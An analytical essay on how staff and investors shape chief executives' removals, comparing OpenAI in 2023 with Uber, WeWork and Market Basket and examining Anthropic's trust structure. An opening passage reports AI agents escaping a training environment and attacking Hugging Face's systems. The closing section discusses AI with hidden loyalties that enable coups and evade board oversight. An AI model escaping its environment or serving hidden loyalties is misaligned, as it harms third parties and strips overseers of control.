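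OpenAI had its own reasons to appoint him when it did. The attorneys general had given it until late October 2026 to have a second director who served only on the Foundation. California's wording called for a "current" Foundation director to fill this role, which suggests that an existing member would leave the company's board. OpenAI appointed a newcomer instead, so nobody had to give up a seat. The *OpenAI Report Card* says this met the requirement but calls it the bare minimum. It also notes that the appointment came soon after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a training environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's attorney general is investigating that incident.

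State attorneys general can wait, which the directors could not do in 2023. A walkout threatens a board within days, but it gives employees little leverage over officials who don't depend on OpenAI surviving the week. However, attorneys general can't dismiss a chief executive just because they no longer believe him.

### The verdict in *Musk v. Altman*

On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-person jury in Oakland unanimously rejected Musk's claims. The main claims were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, according to Gulf News' *Case adds to recent legal setbacks and settlements for mega-billionaire* (2026). Musk accused Altman and Brockman of misusing $38 million he had given to support a charity. Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the jury found he had missed the three-year deadline for suing.

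The jury was advisory, so the decision was up to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who accepted its finding the same day. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it and that she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot", according to Fortune (2026). Musk vowed to appeal, PBS reported, but the judge suggested that he would struggle because whether he had met the deadline was a question of fact.

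The jurors heard Altman's former colleagues describe his conduct, but they decided the case on the dates of Musk's claims, so the verdict is not a finding that Altman was honest with his board. A win for Musk would not have shown that the directors were right to fire Altman, either. Musk's case was about what OpenAI's founders did with a charity's money, and a jury could have accepted all of it and still thought the board was wrong to fire him.

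## Whether staff and investors act the same way at other companies

OpenAI's staff and investors both wanted Sam Altman back in November 2023, but at other companies the two groups have disagreed about a chief executive. At Market Basket, an American supermarket chain, a staff walkout crippled the business in 2014 until the fired chief executive came back, but employees kept working when a new board removed him again in 2025.

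Uber, WeWork and Market Basket are not AI companies, and their disputes are famous because they were bitter. Most boards replace a chief executive without anyone organising a petition, so these cases can't show how often staff revolt. They are more useful for showing what a revolt needs to succeed.

### Uber and WeWork

Travis Kalanick, a founder of the ride-hailing company Uber, resigned as chief executive in June 2017 after five shareholders demanded that he leave, as Jenkins (2017) reported in *‘Nobody Cares About Uber More’*. The New York Times reported that the five, led by the venture capital firm Benchmark, held about 40% of the votes. Uber had been in trouble for months. A former engineer, Susan Fowler, had published an account of sexual harassment there, and outside lawyers had just finished investigating the company's culture.

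Within 12 hours, more than 1,100 Uber employees had signed a letter, reprinted in BGR's *Over 1,000 Uber Employees Want Travis Kalanick Back*, that objected to Kalanick's resignation and to the "associated pressure" from investors and directors, and asked for his return "in an operational role". The signatories made up nearly 10% of Uber's estimated staff, according to Axios' *More than 1,000 Uber employees ask for Travis Kalanick to return*.

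Most employees had not yet seen the petition, so 10% probably understates Kalanick's support. But staff were divided. In BuzzFeed News' *Uber Employees Are Circulating A Petition To Reinstate Travis Kalanick*, one engineer described colleagues as loyal to Kalanick's "cult of personality", while another employee called the petition "ridiculous" and said "hell no" when asked about signing it.

Uber's staff had read about the company's problems for months, whereas OpenAI's staff had only one vague sentence about candour. Uber's staff also had no offer of jobs for everyone at another company, as OpenAI's staff did. This second difference probably mattered less, because employees could sign Uber's petition without threatening to leave. The Uber case therefore gives modest support to the view that OpenAI's staff were reacting to an unexplained firing. The comparison is limited because Uber was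 also about 15 times larger and most of its employees had presumably never worked with Kalanick.

Investors at WeWork, an office-rental company, couldn't outvote its founder, Adam Neumann, because his special shares carried a majority of the votes. But WeWork, which investors had valued at $47 billion in January 2019, was running short of cash. After it published a prospectus that August, potential buyers balked at its losses and at Neumann's private dealings with the company, and the planned share sale collapsed. Neumann resigned as chief executive in September and gave up his voting majority. In October SoftBank, the largest investor, took control in a rescue that offered him a package worth up to $1.7 billion.

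WeWork's roughly 12,500 employees organised nothing for Neumann comparable to the OpenAI staff's letter supporting Altman. Unlike OpenAI's staff, whose shares gave them a reason to want their CEO back, they had reason to be glad that Neumann had gone, because their share options had lost most of their value. About 2,400 WeWork employees lost their jobs that November. A group of employees did write to management, but to ask for fair treatment for those being laid off and to complain about how much Neumann was getting.

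### Market Basket in 2014

*We Are Market Basket*, a business-school case study (Ton, Kochan and Reavis, 2015), describes a company with 25,000 non-union employees, 71 stores and nine shareholders, all members of the Demoulas family. Arthur T. Demoulas had run the company since 2008, although a rival branch of the family, led by his cousin Arthur S., owned 50.5%. One member of that branch had voted with Arthur T., but she changed sides, which gave his opponents control of the board. They fired him in June 2014.

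The board's official complaint resembled the one against Altman. It cited Arthur T.'s "failure to provide information to the Board", according to the Delaware judge Travis Laster's ruling in *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas* (Laster, 2026). In 2009 Arthur T. had told the directors that his style was "not to come back to this board to request and ask for permission".

The family was also fighting over money. In 2013 the new board majority voted to pay shareholders a special dividend of $300 million, which he opposed. Early in 2014 he cut prices by 4%, at an expected cost of $170 million.

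On 18 July 2014, most of Market Basket's 200 head-office workers, 300 warehouse workers and 65 lorry drivers walked out, and they stayed out for six weeks without pay. They were at most about 2% of the workforce, but they stopped deliveries to the stores. Managers and assistant managers from 68 of the 71 stores signed a threat to resign, according to NHPR's *Market Basket Managers*. Some suppliers stopped supplying the chain, and many customers shopped elsewhere. Laster found that the losses nearly bankrupted the company.

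These employees gave up six weeks' wages without a promise of jobs elsewhere like the one Microsoft made to OpenAI's staff. OpenAI's employees never had to take that risk, so this protest is harder to dismiss as a bluff.

They too had mixed motives. Ton and colleagues describe affection for Arthur T., who once phoned an accounts supervisor to apologise for missing her mother's funeral. Employees also feared that the new board would sell the company and cut their pay and benefits. The company paid 15% to 20% of an eligible employee's annual wages into a profit-sharing plan. The board had also brought in two outsiders, one of whom used to run the electronics retailer Radio Shack, to replace a man with over 40 years at the company.

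Some staff were under pressure to take part. According to Labor Notes' *Viewpoint*, store workers said that their managers, who were still being paid, told them to attend rallies and "fight the fight". Most of these workers were part-time, and the company had laid them off during the dispute.

Arthur T. denied any part in the walkout, but Laster didn't believe him. Laster found that Arthur T. had asked his top lieutenant more than once whether store managers would lock the doors if the board fired him.

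The cousins who lost the fight at Market Basket were bought out. Arthur T. and his three sisters agreed in August to pay $1.6 billion for their shares, all of it borrowed, and he returned as chief executive. OpenAI's directors could resign or hold out, but nobody could buy control from them because they had no shares to sell.

### The same chief executive in 2025

The buyout left Arthur T. with about 28% of Market Basket, his sisters with about 61% between them, and a family trust with the rest. He went back to running the company as he had before, and his sisters felt shut out. Starting in 2019, they elected three outside directors, who by late 2023 were a majority of the five-member board. Arthur T. refused to give the new directors his mobile number and told them he didn't use email or text messages.

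The directors did not object to his results, and one of them, Steve Collins, gave him an "A" for running the business. In August 2024 the directors handed him a written list of requests, including budgets, advance notice of large investments, access to other managers and a succession plan. By spring 2025 they had concluded that he would not change.

They then prepared for a fight. One director sounded out a possible interim chief executive, and two of them asked a retired executive whether staff would walk out again, which he doubted. In April 2025 they heard from two people that Arthur T.'s lieutenants were telling employees to be ready to choose sides. They also learned that he had, without telling the board, paid staff $15 million in bonuses to thank them for their support in 2014. The three directors hired lawyers and public relations firms, and formed a committee that excluded the one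 colleague they expected to warn Arthur T.

On 28 May they suspended Arthur T. on full pay. They also suspended his lieutenants, brother-in-law and children, which removed the people most likely to organise a walkout before one had begun. Outside lawyers interviewed 24 current and former employees and reported in September that he had "condoned, and more likely orchestrated" plans for a walkout and boycott if he lost his job. After mediation failed, the board fired him.

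No mass walkout followed, although his allies sought support from the staff. Two suspended executives visited more than 25 company sites, and his spokeswoman promoted a newspaper article calling for a boycott. Chesto (2025), in *What's happening inside Market Basket?*, quoted two of his supporters at headquarters, who described the office as confusing and stressful. One thought it was more hostile than in 2014. But Salem News (2025) found all 22 checkout lines busy at a large store just before Christmas. A customer whose son had worked for the chain in 2014 said employees had kept working this time.

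Fear of dismissal may explain some of the calm, but it is not enough to explain the difference from 2014. In September the board dismissed Sue Dufresne, an employee of 30 years, citing unauthorised comments she had made to two Boston newspapers, according to Tewksbury Carnation's *Market Basket Board Fires Sue Dufresne* (2025). Boston 25 News reported that the board also dismissed several executives loyal to Arthur T. But the 2014 board had fired eight managers it thought were leading the protest, and the protest grew.

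The timing was different, because in 2014 the board fired the organisers only after the walkout had started. Staff also had less reason to fear the new leadership. Existing executives ran the company during the suspension, and the board then made the chief financial officer interim chief executive. Two of the sisters said they did not intend to sell.

Arthur T. also had no obvious way to return to his job. In 2014 he was able to end the dispute by buying out his cousins with his sisters' help, but in 2025 his sisters were the owners who had turned against him. Scott Latham, a business professor at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, told Salem News that Arthur T. lacked leverage as a minority shareholder. Employees who understood this would have had little reason to give up their wages for him.

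The two Market Basket disputes come closest to a controlled comparison in this area. The company, the chief executive and the complaint about him were much the same, but the staff revolted against only one of the removals. Directors elsewhere should therefore not assume that a popular chief executive can always get staff to walk out.

OpenAI's directors could have copied some of what the Market Basket board did, such as the written requests, the suspension and the outside investigation, but they could not have copied the company's ownership. People with a majority of the votes backed the Market Basket directors, while nobody with money in OpenAI backed its board. OpenAI's researchers could also take much of what made the company valuable with them if they left, unlike Market Basket's workers, who would have left the stores behind.

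In April 2026 Laster upheld the removal. According to *There's Only One Boss* (2026), a summary of the ruling by the law firm Goodwin, strong financial results do not protect a chief executive from dismissal. The board also did not have to give Arthur T. enough warning to organise a defence, as long as it did not actively deceive him. OpenAI's charity is also a Delaware corporation. The ruling concerned an ordinary business and came more than two years after Altman's removal, but it makes the OpenAI directors' secrecy look less improper than many critics thought.

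### Who wanted the chief executive back

The five removals compare as follows.

| | Workforce | What staff did | Who held the votes | Side that capital took | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market Basket, 2014 | 25,000 | Six-week walkout; managers at 68 of 71 stores threatened to resign | Two branches of a family, the larger with 50.5% | Split | Chief executive restored after a $1.6 billion buyout |
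| Uber, 2017 | More than 11,000 | Over 1,100 signed for his return | Founders and investors; the five who acted had about 40% | Mostly against him | Left the job but kept a board seat |
| WeWork, 2019 | About 12,500 | No large campaign for his return | The chief executive | Against him | Left with a package worth up to $1.7 billion |
| OpenAI, 2023 | 770 | 747 signed for his return | Directors who elected one another | For him | Restored within five days |
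| Market Basket, 2025 | Over 30,000 | Kept working | His sisters, with about 61% | Mostly against him | Dismissed; a court upheld it |

The chief executive came back only where staff could stop the business and wealthy backers also wanted him back. At Market Basket in 2014, those backers were the chief executive's own side of the family. At OpenAI, they were Microsoft and the venture capital firms. Uber's petitioners had little help from investors. Axios reported that one venture capital investor also wanted Kalanick to return, but the shareholders who had forced him out did not change their minds.

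Five well-known cases can't establish a rule. They do count against the idea that staff loyalty alone decides these disputes.

Investors at Uber and WeWork turned on their founders when the founders threatened the value of their shares, while OpenAI's investors supported a chief executive who was making their shares more valuable. So far, this fits a simple explanation that investors support or oppose a chief executive depending on how he affects the value of their shares.

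Market Basket fits this pattern less well, and it shows that owners will sometimes remove a profitable chief executive because he won't answer to them. Arthur T. was good at his job, and in 2012 the company's operating margin was 7.2%, compared with 4.1% at its competitor Stop & Shop. The cousins who fired him in 2014 may have wanted a larger share of the profits, but that explanation works less well for his sisters, because they and Arthur T. had agreed on payouts to shareholders in 2021. Laster found that the sisters mainly wanted information, respect and a say in who would run the company next.

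But the sisters were defending their own interests as owners. OpenAI's board was supposed to protect the public, if necessary at the investors' expense. Investors did not support that kind of check in any of these five cases.

### Founder control at newer AI companies

Mira Murati and Ilya Sutskever had both seen a board dismiss a founder, and both later founded companies. The Information reported in 2025 that Murati's vote on the board of her company, Thinking Machines Lab, outweighs the votes of all the other directors combined. Other founding staff also hold shares with extra votes and have let her cast those votes. Investors still put $2 billion into the company. They had not yet seen how Murati would run a company, but they gave up the power that Uber's investors had used against Kalanick.

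Less is publicly known about who controls Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence. Its investors put in $3 billion, but it isn't clear from that alone whether they could remove him.

Anthropic disclosed far more when it filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) names two of its seven co-founders, Dario and Daniela Amodei, as chief executive and president. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the filing creates five classes of common stock, only one of which is for sale.

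Two of the other arrangements matter most here. One special share gives Anthropic's co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the directors, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

The two arrangements restrain different people, although it is easy to treat both as safeguards for Anthropic's mission. The founders' share protects the founders from other shareholders. It could let them turn down a profitable but dangerous product without investors overruling them, but it could also let them ignore investors who had discovered that the chief executive was misleading everyone. A founder's veto over shareholders does not check a CEO, and it removes the shareholders' check on a CEO who is also a founder.

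The trust is the part of Anthropic that could check the chief executive, because it chooses most of the directors, and they can dismiss him. The trustees have no obvious financial reason to side with him. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees whose terms are meant to "insulate" them from any financial interest in the company. When the economist Ben Bernanke joined them in 2026, Anthropic called the trust "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI" and said that trustees hold no equity.

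In 2023, OpenAI's board chose its own members, whereas at Anthropic a separate group of trustees can replace directors who protect the chief executive or misuse their power. But the public can't vote for the trustees either, so the arrangement only partly answers the complaint that OpenAI's directors were accountable to nobody.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them. If the trust's directors dismissed Dario Amodei and the other founders objected, the founders would have to win over the staff, as Altman did. OpenAI's employees could only threaten to leave. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's could also use their shares to help the founders win, so the company's structure gives a formal role to the kind of alliance that defeated OpenAI's board.

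Employees could instead agree with the trust and refuse to support the founders, and the dismissal would stand. Nobody knows which side employees would take, because the trust has never publicly tried to remove a chief executive.

The balance may shift as founders leave. According to Lichtenberg, their special voting power ends if the company that holds it has fewer than three of them left for 90 days. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on, though he thinks it looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". In a dispute like OpenAI's, trustees who know how companies should be run might readily dismiss a dishonest chief executive but be slower to dismiss an honest one who was taking too many risks with AI.

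Investors also have less practical leverage over Anthropic than they had over OpenAI in 2023, when OpenAI was still waiting for much of Microsoft's money. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it. But he puts its commitments for computing at roughly $800 billion, so a supplier of computing power could still try to influence a dispute over the chief executive by threatening to withhold it.

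The terms at Thinking Machines and Anthropic show what investors will accept to own part of a leading AI company, but not that they like checks on chief executives. People who buy Anthropic's public shares accept the founders' control and the trust's power together, and most may not be thinking about either.

### Staff who press for limits

AI company employees have also organised to restrain what their companies do. In February 2026 the US Department of Defense pressed Anthropic to drop its restrictions on using its AI for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Hundreds of employees at Google and dozens at OpenAI responded with an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, asking their own leaders to refuse the same demands. The next month, more than 30 Google and OpenAI employees supported Anthropic in court after the government tried to exclude it from defence work.

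These employees were asking their companies to give up possible revenue and support a competitor. Their request is hard to explain by greed, and it counts against the view that AI staff will oppose any restriction that might cost their company money. Organising across companies also made sense, because a limit at one laboratory achieves little if the customer can go to another.

The campaign is weaker evidence about checks on a chief executive. The signatories wanted their leaders to stand firm against the government, not to give up any power. They were also a small minority of the two workforces, and some signed anonymously. OpenAI soon made its own agreement with the department, which Altman said contained the same two limits. Its staff did not threaten to leave in anything like the numbers of November 2023.

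A chief executive who wanted to ignore such a limit would still have to consider how many employees might refuse to work on the project. OpenAI's later staff campaigns relied on the same power to withhold their work. Employees can use that power to oppose a chief executive as well as to support one, as long as the company still needs them.

### If AI does more of the laboratory's work

That condition may not last. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. A lab that succeeded would need fewer people to produce its next model.

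*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines the same change on a larger scale, mainly the risk of people seizing control of a country. It argues that even dictators have needed soldiers and officials who could refuse to obey. If AI systems could do their work, a small group could take power without persuading many others to help. The report warns about AI that is openly loyal to a leader, AI with hidden loyalties that its developers built in, and a few people having sole access to the most capable systems. It says the heads of AI companies are among those who might gain such power.

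Inside a company, the change would at first make it easier for a board to dismiss a chief executive. The hypothetical board could accept at most a 44% chance of a mass exit, because its company would be nearly useless without staff. If AI systems could keep the company half as useful after the staff left, that limit would rise to 80%, and a letter with 747 signatures would worry the board much less.

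This assumes that the AI systems would work for whomever the board appointed. If the chief executive controlled access to them, or someone had trained them to favour him, the directors could dismiss him and find that his replacement could not run the company. A board in that position would need to know who could instruct the systems and who could shut them off. OpenAI's directors in 2023 had to deal with people, who could at least be persuaded.

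Partial automation might also increase the power of the staff who remain. About 2% of Market Basket's workforce was enough to cut off its stores, because nobody else was ready to do their work. A few dozen researchers whom AI could not yet replace might have similar power over a laboratory, which they could use for or against its chief executive.

If AI eventually replaced staff, they would lose the ability to warn the board as well as the ability to walk out. OpenAI's directors learned of the case against Altman through people who had worked with him, especially Murati. AI agents that reported only to the chief executive might never send the board such evidence. Directors would no longer have to fear a staff revolt in support of the chief executive, but the chief executive would not have to fear a revolt by staff either.
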